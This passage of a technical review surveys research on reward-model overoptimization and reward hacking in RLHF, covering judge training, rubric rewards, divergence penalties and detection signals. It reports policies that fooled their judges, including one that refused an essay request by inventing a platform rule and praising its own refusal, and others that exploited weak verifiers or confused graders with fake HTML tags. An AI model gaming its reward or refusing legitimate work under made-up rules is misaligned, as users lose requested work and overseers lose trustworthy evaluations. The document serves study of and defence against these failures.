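The judges in the experiment differed in training method as well as format, and the reasoning judges might have done better with another kind of training. Raychev and colleagues also found that a judge can be trained too long. A 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge agreed with the gold evaluator on 79.2% of pairs after 250 training steps and on 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step version trained a better policy.

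The gold evaluator may have favoured the winning judges because, like them, it was an answer-only Qwen3 model. If fine-tuned judges revert to their original models' preferences on unfamiliar text, the gold evaluator and the answer-only judges could share preferences that people don't have. Raychev and colleagues raised this possibility but did not test it.

A second judge, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, compared the best policies in two of the settings. The answer-only policies won 42 of 80 comparisons, or 52.5%, with an interval from 42% to 63%. They won 17 of 40 in the setting with a 4-billion-parameter training judge and 25 of 40 in the setting with a 14-billion-parameter one. High gold ratings didn't guarantee varied writing. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the best answer-only policy began with the same line.

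Each setting had only one training run, and the intervals in the table come only from resampling stored comparisons, so they leave out variation between training runs. Three of the eight intervals include zero. Ratings could also change quickly. In the separate set of ratings, a policy trained by an off-the-shelf reasoning judge trailed one trained by a fine-tuned reasoning judge by 163 points at step 450 and led it by 41 at step 460. Averaging each run's five best ratings reduces this noise, and policies trained by answer-only judges still rated higher in seven of the eight settings, by an average of 107 points.

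### A gold judge that the policy learned to fool

Liu and colleagues found the opposite. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, and they trained Qwen3 judges on its scores. Every policy trained with an answer-only judge eventually overoptimized. Larger judges, up to 14 billion parameters, raised the peak gold score and delayed the decline but did not prevent it, and a KL penalty did not prevent it either. With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, gold scores kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then rapidly.

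The late jump came from responses that tricked the gold judge. For example, one prompt asked for at least 350 words on habits to change to become successful. The policy, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, refused, claiming that platform rules prohibited writing essays. It then wrote a marker for the end of its response, praised the refusal as correct, and invented a rule that banned exactly this request. The researchers found the same strategy in all of the more than 100 responses they inspected. They revised the gold judge's instructions several times to warn against the strategy, but the judge still gave these responses high scores.

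The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which compares responses as the judge for Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark. On the creative writing part, the policy scored 89.6%, compared with 92.4% for OpenAI's o3 and 85.2% for Gemini 2.5.

The gold score showed no peak for this policy, so by that measure alone its KL budget would look unlimited, but the policy had stopped doing what users asked. This is an extreme case of an error shared by the proxy and gold models, and GPT-4.1 didn't expose it either.

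The two studies may conflict less than their main findings suggest. Liu and colleagues first trained their reasoning judges to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning, and then applied GRPO. When they skipped the imitation step, the policies overoptimized as they had with answer-only judges. Raychev and colleagues trained their reasoning judges with GRPO alone. In both studies, then, the judges that did better had been trained to imitate the gold judge, either its verdicts alone or its reasoning. The studies provide less evidence about whether reasoning helps a judge track what people want.

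More reasoning did help in Liu and colleagues' setup. They trained 8-billion-parameter judges to write analyses averaging 43 tokens, 200 tokens or 982 tokens, and the judge with the shortest analyses was the easiest to exploit. Reasoning at length takes a lot of compute, however, because the judge must analyse every response the policy generates in training. The researchers used as many machines to run the judge as to train the policy.

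### Whether test accuracy predicts value in training

Developers usually choose reward models by their accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons. *RewardBench* (2024) introduced the first public toolkit for measuring this accuracy, with 2,985 prompts, each paired with a better and a worse response. The scores take little compute to produce, but they may not predict how good a policy trained with the reward model will be.

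Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, tested the prediction directly. They trained language models against different reward models, then put the results on Chatbot Arena, a website where the public votes between anonymous models. Among the top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse language models. A benchmark that separated older reward models may no longer usefully distinguish the best ones.

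*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* measured the correlation between accuracy and policy quality using ten reward models, each trained with a different share of labels flipped. Each model served in turn as the gold model for the other nine. The rank correlation was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. Another 2025 paper, by Kim, Kang and colleagues, examined how overoptimization can be used to evaluate reward models, and Raychev and colleagues cite it as further evidence that accuracy can be a poor predictor of policy quality. In the experiments of Liu and colleagues, a 14-billion-parameter answer-only judge agreed with the gold judge slightly more than a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did (87.8 against 85.9, where 100 is perfect agreement). But only the policies trained with the reasoning judge kept rising in gold score.

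Part of the reason is that accuracy counts every error equally, while training does not. Consider a pair of responses with a difference in log-ratios of $\Delta$ under the policy. With the right label, the DPO loss is $-\log\sigma(\lambda\Delta)$, and with the wrong one it is $-\log\sigma(-\lambda\Delta)$. Because $\sigma(z)+\sigma(-z)=1$, the gradients differ by exactly

$$\lambda\,\nabla_\theta\Delta$$

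The damage therefore depends on which pairs the judge got wrong. The effects of wrong labels partly cancel when they push the policy's weights in different directions, but add up when every wrong label favours padding.

Accuracy also ignores the spread of the scores. If a policy chooses among whole responses with adjustable log-odds, the gradient of its average reward for response $y$ is

$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-\bar r\big)$$

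where $\bar r$ is the policy's average reward. Dividing every reward by 1,000 preserves all rankings, and so the accuracy, but makes learning a thousand times slower. A reward model with little variance across the policy's own responses can thus be accurate and still teach the policy very little. GRPO rescales rewards within each group, which corrects a uniformly small spread. It can't help when every response in the group gets the same score.

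*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) even argues that some reward errors help. Suppose the reference policy gives an excellent answer 1% of the time, a mediocre one 50% and a bad one 49%, with true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. With a KL penalty weight of 0.2, optimizing the true reward raises the average from 0.26 to 0.56. Optimizing a faulty reward model that scores the mediocre answer 0 raises the average true reward to 0.70, because the faulty model doesn't draw the policy toward mediocre answers.

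This error doesn't extend the KL budget, though. It takes the policy to a KL of 2.1 nats instead of 0.7, and optimizing the true reward to that KL would have given 0.77. At any fixed KL, the exact solution for the true reward is the best possible policy, so an error can help only if the developer set the penalty too high or the training algorithm falls short of that solution.

### What a benchmark of resistance would measure

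A benchmark of resistance to optimization would measure how true reward changes as a policy optimizes the reward model. Developers would optimize the same reference policy against each reward model and have an independent judge rate the responses at many values of KL. They could then report the highest true reward, the KL at which it occurs, and how much true reward falls when KL increases by a fixed amount beyond that point.

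Frick and colleagues' benchmark contains a small version of this test. It has 32 responses from one language model for each of 2,555 prompts with checkable answers. The reward model selects the response it scores highest among the first k, for each k from 1 to 32, and plotting the share of correct selections against k gives a curve. Any drop from the curve's peak to its end directly measures overoptimization.

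Many reward models led to overoptimization on programming problems. Their accuracy at picking the correct program from a pair with one correct and one incorrect ranged from 74% for one 8-billion-parameter model to 49%, no better than chance, for a 340-billion-parameter one.

Frick and colleagues describe the KL from 32 samples as similar to that of training with PPO. By the best-of-n formula it is 2.5 nats, a quarter of the 2022 limit of 10, so a reward model that passes could still fail long before that limit. Sampling more responses would reach a larger KL but would still only select among the reference policy's responses. The invented platform policies appeared after hundreds of training steps, so best-of-n might have missed them at any practical $n$. A full benchmark would also train policies against the reward model, ideally at several sizes, and have people read some of the responses.

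*Probing Preference Representations* (2025) proposes an alternative that takes fewer resources. It tests whether a reward model's internal representation captures six separate dimensions of preference, and reports that the results correlate strongly with the quality of trained models. The test could help developers choose between reward models, but it doesn't measure how far a policy can be optimized against them.

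### Turning a list of criteria into a score

A rubric breaks a judgement into explicit criteria for one prompt. A language model called the verifier marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the weighted share that the response meets:

$$R(x,y)=\frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $s_k$ is 1 if the response meets it and 0 if not.

Suppose a user describes alarming symptoms and asks for the likely diagnosis. The first rubric has three criteria:

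| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the correct diagnosis | 3 | met | met | met |
| Calls it a medical emergency | 3 | met | met | not met |
| Mentions the usual treatment | 1 | met | met | met |
| **Score** | | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| Added: says urgent imaging is needed to confirm it | 3 | met | not met | not met |
| **New score** | | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.40 |

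The first rubric scores C lowest but gives A and B the same score, so the policy gets no extra reward for producing A over B. The added criterion breaks the tie. It comes from a case in *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), where two strong answers about a patient with serious symptoms tied until the rubric required urgent imaging. The weights here are invented.

Rubrics can also list flaws, and a response earns the points for each flaw by avoiding it. If the rubric in the table also listed stating a wrong dose as a flaw worth 2 points, an answer that met every other criterion but got the dose wrong would score 10 out of 12, or 0.83.

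### Accuracy among the best responses

Zhang and colleagues argue that errors among the best responses cause most overoptimization. Their model assumes that true reward is spread evenly between 0 and 1 over the reference policy's responses. The proxy may put the responses in a different order, but its scores have the same even spread. With a penalty weight of $\lambda$, the exact solution of the KL-penalized objective has an average true reward of

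$$\frac{\int_0^1 g(u)\,e^{u/\lambda}\,du}{\int_0^1 e^{u/\lambda}\,du}$$

where $g(u)$ is the true reward of a response with proxy reward $u$. The KL depends only on $\lambda$, and not on whether the proxy's order is right.

The exponential concentrates the weight at the top of the proxy's ranking. At 1.3 nats, 63% of the policy's responses come from the proxy's top tenth. At 10 nats, half come from the top 1/86,000. We can learn almost nothing about such a small group from the proxy's accuracy on ordinary pairs of responses.

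The policy's win rate against the reference policy can rise and then fall even without extreme errors in the proxy. If the proxy ranks the worse half of responses correctly and the better half in reverse, the win rate rises to about 63% at a KL of less than one nat, then falls back toward 50% as KL grows. By contrast, Zhang and colleagues find that a proxy that ranks only the top tenth correctly gives nearly the best possible win rate at moderate KL.

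This fits a result in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*. For PPO, the reward model's accuracy best predicted policy quality when the test compared top responses with middling ones. For best-of-n, which optimized less strongly in those experiments, accuracy was a better predictor when the test compared middling responses with poor ones.

In practice, the reference policy rarely writes excellent responses to learn from. Stronger models can supply them, but a scalar reward model may learn to recognize those models' style instead of response quality. When Zhang and colleagues added 5,000 such responses to a scalar model's training data, the policy did not improve. A rubric is less prone to this problem because it scores only the listed criteria. The researchers therefore had GPT-4.1 compare the two highest-scoring responses from strong models, write criteria that distinguished them, and repeat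 the process with the revised rubric.

With rubrics written from the prompt alone, the verifier picked the better of two strong responses 40.3% of the time, counting ties as errors. After four rounds of refining the rubrics with responses from varied strong models, accuracy rose to 47.9%. On weaker responses, it rose from 66.2% to 69.8%. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy trained on the refined medical rubrics won 34.4% of comparisons with a stronger version of the model, up from 21.7% with the initial rubrics. In long training runs on medicine and finance, policies trained on the initial rubrics peaked early and declined fast, while those trained on the refined rubrics declined only late in training.

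GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the win rates, which could inflate the gains. Scores also rose from 0.300 to 0.351 on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. The delay was measured in training steps, so its size in nats is unknown. Even the refined rubrics picked the better of two strong responses at most half the time, which leaves many errors for further optimization to exploit.

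### Exploiting the verifier and the rubric

A policy can exploit a rubric reward by fooling the verifier or by meeting criteria that leave out something important. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between these two problems. The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policies on medical and scientific questions with either a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models from different companies applied the same rubrics to the same responses.

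Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the verifier had newly marked as met and measured the share that the whole panel rejected. With the weak verifier, this share grew from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong verifier, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Both verifiers made similar kinds of errors, giving credit when a response met only part of a criterion, implied something it should have stated, or was merely on the right topic. Errors grew about as much with 14- and 32-billion-parameter policies as with the 7-billion-parameter one, so larger policies weren't clearly better at exploiting the weak verifier.

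The strong verifier did not solve the second problem. The panel preferred the trained policy's medical answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when it compared overall quality without them. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's answers gained 1.07 points in completeness but lost 0.85 in factual correctness, 1.10 in relevance and 2.91 in conciseness.

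The rubrics' weighting may explain this. About 90% of the weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format, and under 9% rewarded correctness or the absence of a flaw. In the worked example, answer A could add two pages of loosely related advice and several false statements and still score 1.00. The wrong-dose criterion would catch one such error, but no rubric can list every possible error. HealthBench has a milder form of the same imbalance, which may be why scores on it kept rising under the strong verifier.

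Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to detect the first problem without a panel. They sampled responses from the policy with the rubric in its instructions, then measured how much less likely those responses were without the rubric. The average difference per token estimates the KL divergence between the two versions of the policy. This difference shrinks as the policy learns to write what the rubric rewards without being shown the rubric. In all four runs, it was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score, while the training verifier's score kept rising to the end of the run, or nearly to the end. This method would miss a flaw in the rubric, because the rubric defines the behaviour being measured.

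In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) observed the familiar rise and fall of the gold score with a fixed rubric. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, and took the gold score from Claude Sonnet 4.6's grades of the policy's answers to questions from other datasets. In medicine, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training verifier's score climbed to 72%. In science, the gold score fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600.

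Yang and colleagues remove a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that no single criterion rewards a shortcut every time. They score all responses to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, which keeps the scores comparable. Near-duplicate criteria weaken the effect. If three criteria reward the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three are removed only one time in eight. They therefore also tested removing similar criteria together.

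At a 50% rate, dropout raised the average gold score late in training from 50.4% to 57.4% in science and from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine. The peak score rose much less, from 67.5% to 69.8% in science and from 31.2% to 31.5% in medicine, and in science the peak came at about the same step. The method mostly reduces how far the gold score falls when training continues past the peak. It can't supply a missing criterion. That is closer to the aim of *RubricArmor* (2026), a method that repairs defects in rubrics before training begins.

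## Training methods that slow or bound exploitation

Developers can change how they train the policy even when the reward model is fixed. Some methods only stop the policy earlier on the same curve of gold reward against KL, which prevents no more damage than saving an earlier checkpoint would. Others reach a higher gold reward, either at the same KL or at a higher peak. To distinguish the two, an experiment must give each method its best penalty weight and stopping point, because almost any restraint looks good compared with a policy trained far past its peak.

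### What a KL penalty can change

RLHF with a penalty weight of $\lambda$ maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(x,y)]-\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The exact solution described earlier is an exponential tilting of the reference policy:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}\big]$$

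To see why this policy is the best one, rearrange the formula as DPO does, which gives $r=\lambda\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\lambda\log Z$. Substituting this into the objective for a single prompt turns it into

$$\lambda\log Z-\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

Only the divergence depends on $\pi$. It is never negative and equals zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$, so no other policy does as well.

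Each value of the KL penalty weight $\lambda$ gives the policy with the highest proxy reward for its KL. Lowering $\lambda$ moves this policy along a single curve toward higher KL, so choosing $\lambda$ amounts to choosing where to stop. This fits the 2022 finding that the penalty did no more than early stopping. Another method can do better only by giving up proxy reward on responses where the proxy is likely to be wrong. Without gold labels, its designers have to guess which responses those are, for example ones that the reference policy rarely gives.

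### Making rare responses expensive

KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two policies' probabilities. Chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself:

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]-1$$

The difference is largest for responses that start out rare. Suppose a prompt has only two possible outcomes, and training makes one of them more common:

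| Change in one outcome's probability | KL divergence (nats) | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 90% | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| One in a million to 1% | 0.08 | 100 |

In the bottom row, the chi-squared divergence is 0.01 × 10,000 + 0.99 × 0.99 − 1, or about 100. Making the rare outcome 10,000 times as common is less than a quarter as large a change as the one in the top row when measured by KL, but more than 150 times as large when measured by chi-squared.

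Suppose the rare outcome is a trick that scores 10 points more than the ordinary response, and the penalty weight is 0.5. The optimal policy uses the trick 99.8% of the time with a KL penalty, but about 11 times in a million with a chi-squared penalty. The chi-squared weight would have to fall to about 0.0005 for the trick to reach 1% of responses.

A chi-squared limit also protects against some heavy-tailed errors that no KL limit can contain. If the error has a standard deviation of $s$ over the reference policy's responses, a policy with chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$ from the reference can raise the average error by at most $s\sqrt{\chi^2}$. This bound requires the variance to be finite, so it doesn't cover errors with the heaviest tails.

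However, a chi-squared penalty limits a rare excellent response as much as a rare one that exploits the reward. If the outcome in the example really were 10 points better, the policy would miss nearly all of the gain. The penalty raises gold reward only when high scores on rare responses are mostly mistakes.

### Proxies that correlate with true reward

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, worked out when a chi-squared penalty guarantees an improvement in true reward. They assume that proxy and true reward have a positive correlation $\rho$ over the reference policy's responses, and that the trained policy gives only responses the reference policy could give. They define reward hacking as a fall in true reward below the reference policy's level, so a policy whose true reward has dropped somewhat from its peak may not count as reward hacking.

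Suppose we measure both rewards in standard deviations over the reference policy's responses. The proxy $U$ is then $\rho V+\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,N$, where $V$ is true reward and $N$ is an error uncorrelated with it. Training can raise the average of $N$ by at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. If the average proxy reward rises by $\Delta U$, the average true reward changes by

$$\Delta V\;\ge\;\frac1\rho\Big(\Delta U-\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\Big)$$

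The result doesn't require errors to be independent of quality, so it covers the dependent errors that probably caused the 2022 decline. But it guarantees an improvement only for small budgets. With a Gaussian proxy, a KL-penalized policy that raises proxy reward by $\Delta U$ has a KL of $\Delta U^2/2$ and a chi-squared divergence of $e^{\Delta U^2}-1$. The bound stays positive up to a KL of about 1.4 nats if $\rho$ is 0.9 and 2.8 nats if $\rho$ is 0.99. True reward may keep rising well beyond that, but the theorem no longer rules out a fall.

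Laidlaw and colleagues compared chi-squared and KL penalties in RLHF, using a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. They ran five random seeds and reported each method at the penalty weight that gave the highest true reward. The median true reward was 16.94 with a chi-squared penalty, 16.81 with a KL penalty, 16.37 for the reference policy, and 9.16 without any penalty. Most of the benefit came from using either penalty. The chi-squared advantage of 0.13 is less than half the standard deviation between seeds for KL, so it is only weak evidence that chi-squared reaches a higher peak true reward.

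They found a much larger effect for agents that act over many steps. An agent's occupancy measure is the distribution of situations it reaches and actions it takes there. Two agents can choose almost the same actions in every situation and still have very different occupancy measures, because they end up in different situations. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy reward was higher when less money was spent on insulin. A policy that gave only slightly less insulin at each step let patients' glucose drift far outside the healthy range.

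Penalizing changes in the agent's choices didn't help in this simulation. True reward was −73.4 thousand with a KL penalty, compared with −72.6 thousand for the reference policy. Penalizing changes in occupancy raised it to −48.9 thousand with KL and −47.6 thousand with chi-squared, not far from the −43.4 thousand of a policy trained on the true reward. The choice of what to penalize mattered far more than the choice of divergence. For a chatbot that gives a single response, occupancy and choice are the same thing, but Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ as language models hold longer conversations and use tools.

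Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, replaced the bound with an exact worst case. Their policy maximizes the lowest true reward that any reward function with the assumed correlation could give it. In the same units, the change from the reference policy is

$$\rho\,\Delta U-\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-\Delta U^2}$$

This bound is never lower than that of Laidlaw and colleagues. But when proxy reward rises, both bounds are positive under the same condition, $\Delta U^2>(1-\rho^2)\chi^2$, so the new one doesn't guarantee an improvement for any additional policies.

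In experiments that included RLHF, the method achieved better worst-case rewards than the earlier one, but its true reward was only competitive. It therefore protects against other possible true rewards, but there is no clear evidence that it reaches a higher peak under the actual one. Liu and colleagues chose $\rho$ by worst-case reward, whereas the earlier method's penalty was chosen using the true reward. They acknowledge that nobody has a principled way to pick $\rho$.

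### Pessimism and coverage

A pessimistic algorithm optimizes a lower bound on reward instead of a best estimate. If the data contain few responses similar to a particular response, its true reward could be far below the estimate, so the policy should avoid it unless the estimate is high enough to compensate.

How uncertain the scores are depends on coverage, which is how well the reference policy's responses represent those of another policy $\pi$. The coverage coefficient is

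$$C^{\pi}=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]=1+\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

If a reward model has a mean squared error of $\varepsilon^2$ on the reference policy's responses, its average error on the responses of a policy $\pi$ is at most $\sqrt{C^{\pi}\varepsilon^2}$, where $C^{\pi}$ is the policy's coverage coefficient. Suppose a policy keeps only responses that rank in the top 1/22,000 of the reference policy's. Its KL is about 10 nats and its coverage coefficient is 22,000, whose square root is about 148. A reward model that is typically off by 0.1 points on the reference policy's responses could be off by almost 15 points on average on this policy's. A chi-squared penalty grows with this possible error, so it is a form of pessimism.

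*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) argues that overoptimization is avoidable, because it comes from existing algorithms using comparison data badly rather than from the data containing too little information. The paper's alternative, χPO, changes one line of DPO. It replaces the logarithm of the probability ratio with the ratio plus its logarithm, which adds a chi-squared penalty to the usual KL penalty. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and $\lambda$ is 0.1, the optimal policy can make a response at most about 11 times as likely as before, compared with about 22,000 times under a KL penalty alone.

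With $n$ comparisons, χPO falls short of any policy $\pi^*$ by at most a constant multiple of $\sqrt{C^{\pi^*}/n}$. The data therefore need to cover only one good policy, while DPO's guarantee requires them to cover every policy training might produce. The proof assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the network can represent the optimal policy, and that implicit rewards stay within a fixed range. The best penalty weight also depends on $C^{\pi^*}$, which nobody knows in advance.

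Even with pessimism, learning a policy far from the reference takes many comparisons, because a policy's coverage coefficient is at least $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$. A developer would need $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as many comparisons to keep the same guarantee for a policy that filters responses at 20 nats instead of 10. Aouad and colleagues' recommended budget of $\log(pM)$ implies the same increase for ten more nats, although they derived it from a different model.

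### Pessimistic best-of-n

Pessimism can also improve selection without any training. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analysed how far best-of-$N$ falls short of a good policy with coverage coefficient $C$. With rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the shortfall is at most

$$\frac{C}{N}+\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$$

More draws raise the chance that the candidates include a good response, which reduces the first term, but also the chance that the reward model overrates one of them, which increases the second. If $C$ is 100 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, the sum is lowest at about 740 draws, where it is 0.41. No algorithm can guarantee a shortfall below about $\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$, which is 0.1 in this example.

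Their algorithm reaches that limit, up to constants, by sampling from the policy that a chi-squared penalty would produce. It gives each response a weight of $\max\{0,(r-c)/\lambda\}$ and chooses the cutoff $c$ so that the weights average 1. Suppose four responses score 1, 2, 3 and 6, and $\lambda$ is 2. The cutoff is then 1, and the weights are 0, 0.5, 1 and 2.5. Best-of-4 always returns the response that scored 6, while sampling by weight returns it 62.5% of the time. After choosing the cutoff, the algorithm draws a fresh batch of responses and accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight. More draws make the sampling more accurate without strengthening the optimization, which $\lambda$ alone controls.

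On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, best-of-$N$ accuracy rose and then fell as $N$ grew, while the accuracy of Huang and colleagues' pessimistic algorithm did not fall. The algorithm's main benefit is that drawing too many responses no longer reduces accuracy. Huang and colleagues also report several cases in which it reached a higher true reward than best-of-$N$, but the number of draws had not been tuned in those cases. They prove that well-tuned best-of-$N$ already comes close to the best achievable performance if every response of the target policy is reasonably common under the reference policy.

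### Bounding the reward and its components

Developers can also limit the reward for very high scores. One way is to subtract a typical score for the prompt and pass the result through the logistic function $\sigma$, which keeps every reward between 0 and 1. Suppose a typical response scores 0, a sound one scores 2 and a hack scores 6. With the raw scores and a penalty weight of 0.5, training multiplies the odds of the sound response over the typical one by 55, and the odds of the hack over the sound one by 2,981. With bounded scores and a penalty weight that keeps the first factor at 55, the second falls to 3.4.

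Bounding the reward with a logistic function doesn't change best-of-n results, because best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, which the function preserves. In reinforcement learning, bounding can raise gold reward if the highest scores are mostly errors, but like clipping, it discards information when those scores are accurate.

When a reward is a sum of measurable components, developers can cap each one. For example, they can maximize total reward while keeping average length below 300 words. Training lowers the weight on length whenever the average exceeds 300 and raises it back toward its original value when the average falls below 300.

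Caps can raise quality at a given KL because the policy can use nats for quality that it would otherwise have used on a bias. In the earlier Gaussian example of a reward model biased toward long and confident answers, optimizing to 10 nats raised quality by 4 standard deviations and length and confidence by 1 each. If the developer caps length at its initial average, quality rises by 4.1 and confidence by 1.5. Capping both raises quality by 4.5, the maximum possible at 10 nats. But the caps have to cover every bias, and deciding where each component stops being useful usually takes gold labels.

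Liu and colleagues also developed a version for rewards made of known components with uncertain weights. It trains the policy against the worst combination of weights that fits the assumed correlation. This version gave the best worst-case result when the list of components was correct, but its performance declined when the evaluation used components missing from training.

### Avoiding sharp peaks

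The proxy may also be wrong where its score changes sharply. If true reward changes little between similar responses, but the proxy gives two nearly identical responses very different scores, at least one score must be wrong. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that hacks often occur at such sharp peaks, so they steer training toward flat regions, where small changes to the policy's weights barely alter the reward.

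Their objective subtracts the squared size of the gradient from the average proxy reward $J$:

$$J(\phi)-\gamma\,\|\nabla_\phi J(\phi)\|^2$$

Here $\phi$ stands for the policy's weights and $\gamma$ controls the strength of the penalty. Training estimates the extra term by computing the gradient, taking a small step along it, and computing the gradient again. In the mathematics runs, this lengthened each policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the responses took 7.4 seconds. The supporting proof assumes continuous actions with Gaussian noise, so it doesn't apply directly to language models.

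Before testing this penalty, they tried reference resets, which regularly replace the reference policy in the KL penalty with the current policy. They continued training for many steps after the reward levelled off, because the gradient shrank only then. On Reddit summaries, with an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the gold judge, the policies won these shares of comparisons with the reference summaries:

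| Policy | Fixed KL penalty | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 82.5% | 82.0% |

For the 1-billion-parameter model, they also plotted gold score against KL from the original policy. Resets did better than every weight of the KL penalty they tried, which is direct evidence that resets raise the gold score at a given KL and don't just stop optimization earlier. Each stage multiplies a response's probability by $e^{r/\lambda}$, so $i$ stages solved exactly would give the same result as one run with a weight of $\lambda/i$. The benefit must therefore come from the path that training takes, since real runs never reach the exact solution.

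The explicit gradient penalty also reached higher win rates than the KL penalty. Ackermann and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 models on AlpacaFarm instructions, with GPT-4.1 Nano supplying the preferences and judging the results. They tuned each method's strength and stopped runs early according to win rate, so the results compare each method near its best. The gradient penalty achieved win rates of 18.5%, 29.2% and 59.2% for models of 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, compared with 16.9%, 27.6% and 52.8% for the KL penalty. Without a KL value for each policy, we can't tell whether the gradient penalty let the policy move further from the initial model before win rate peaked, or only raised the peak.

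The gains were larger when the judge was easy to fool. When a 1.5-billion-parameter language model graded answers to GSM8K, an unregularized policy of the same size learned to confuse the grader with brackets and made-up HTML tags, and its true accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. Accuracy reached 55.5% with a KL penalty and 67.8% with the gradient penalty.

A proxy can also be wrong over a broad, flat region. For example, a reward model that overrates long answers may overrate thousands of similar ones by about the same amount, so none would stand out as a sharp peak. Ackermann and colleagues warn that the gradient penalty could encourage reward hacking in such cases, though they didn't observe this failure.

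### Keeping updates in trusted directions

Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, limit the direction of updates. They first train the policy briefly on clean, supervised examples and record how each weight matrix changes. Singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into separate directions ordered by strength, identifies the strongest directions of that change. During reinforcement learning, they project each gradient $G$ onto those directions:

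$$G'=U\Lambda U^{\top}G$$

The columns of $U$ are the trusted directions, and $\Lambda$ weights them by their strength in the clean training. The method keeps between 1 and 10 directions.

They tested it on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that could earn reward on mathematics problems through a planted loophole. The true reward comes from an evaluation without the loophole:

| Method | Peak true reward | After one pass through the data | After two |
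|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularization | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Projection, 1 direction | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Projection, 5 directions | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Projection, 10 directions | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

After two passes, training with the projection appears to succeed where ordinary training fails completely, but the difference at the peak is small. A developer who stopped ordinary training at the right moment would get 93% of the best result in the table. The projection mainly saves the developer from having to find that moment.

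Some of the higher peak could also come from the clean examples, which ordinary training didn't use. Deng and colleagues call the work preliminary, and it covers one model and one loophole. A bias toward long answers might be harder to block, because learning to write better answers may use some of the same directions.

### Finding the peak without gold labels

Ackermann and colleagues found that the gradient grew as the policy began to exploit errors in its judge. But it also grew after each reference reset, while the proxy reward was climbing quickly, so a larger gradient alone doesn't show that hacking has begun. The gradient also wouldn't grow if the policy settled into a flat region where the proxy reward is wrong, so this kind of hacking would go undetected.

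Deng and colleagues propose directional drift as a signal of reward hacking. They compared the main direction of the weight changes at steps 20 and 80, using a similarity score on which 1 means identical. The score averaged about 0.8 in a clean run and about 0.2 lower in a hacking run, where it fell below 0.1 in some layers. But the hacking policy's proxy reward levelled off near its maximum within about 50 steps, before the second measurement. The score can therefore tell the two runs apart afterwards, but the result doesn't show that a developer could have stopped training in time.

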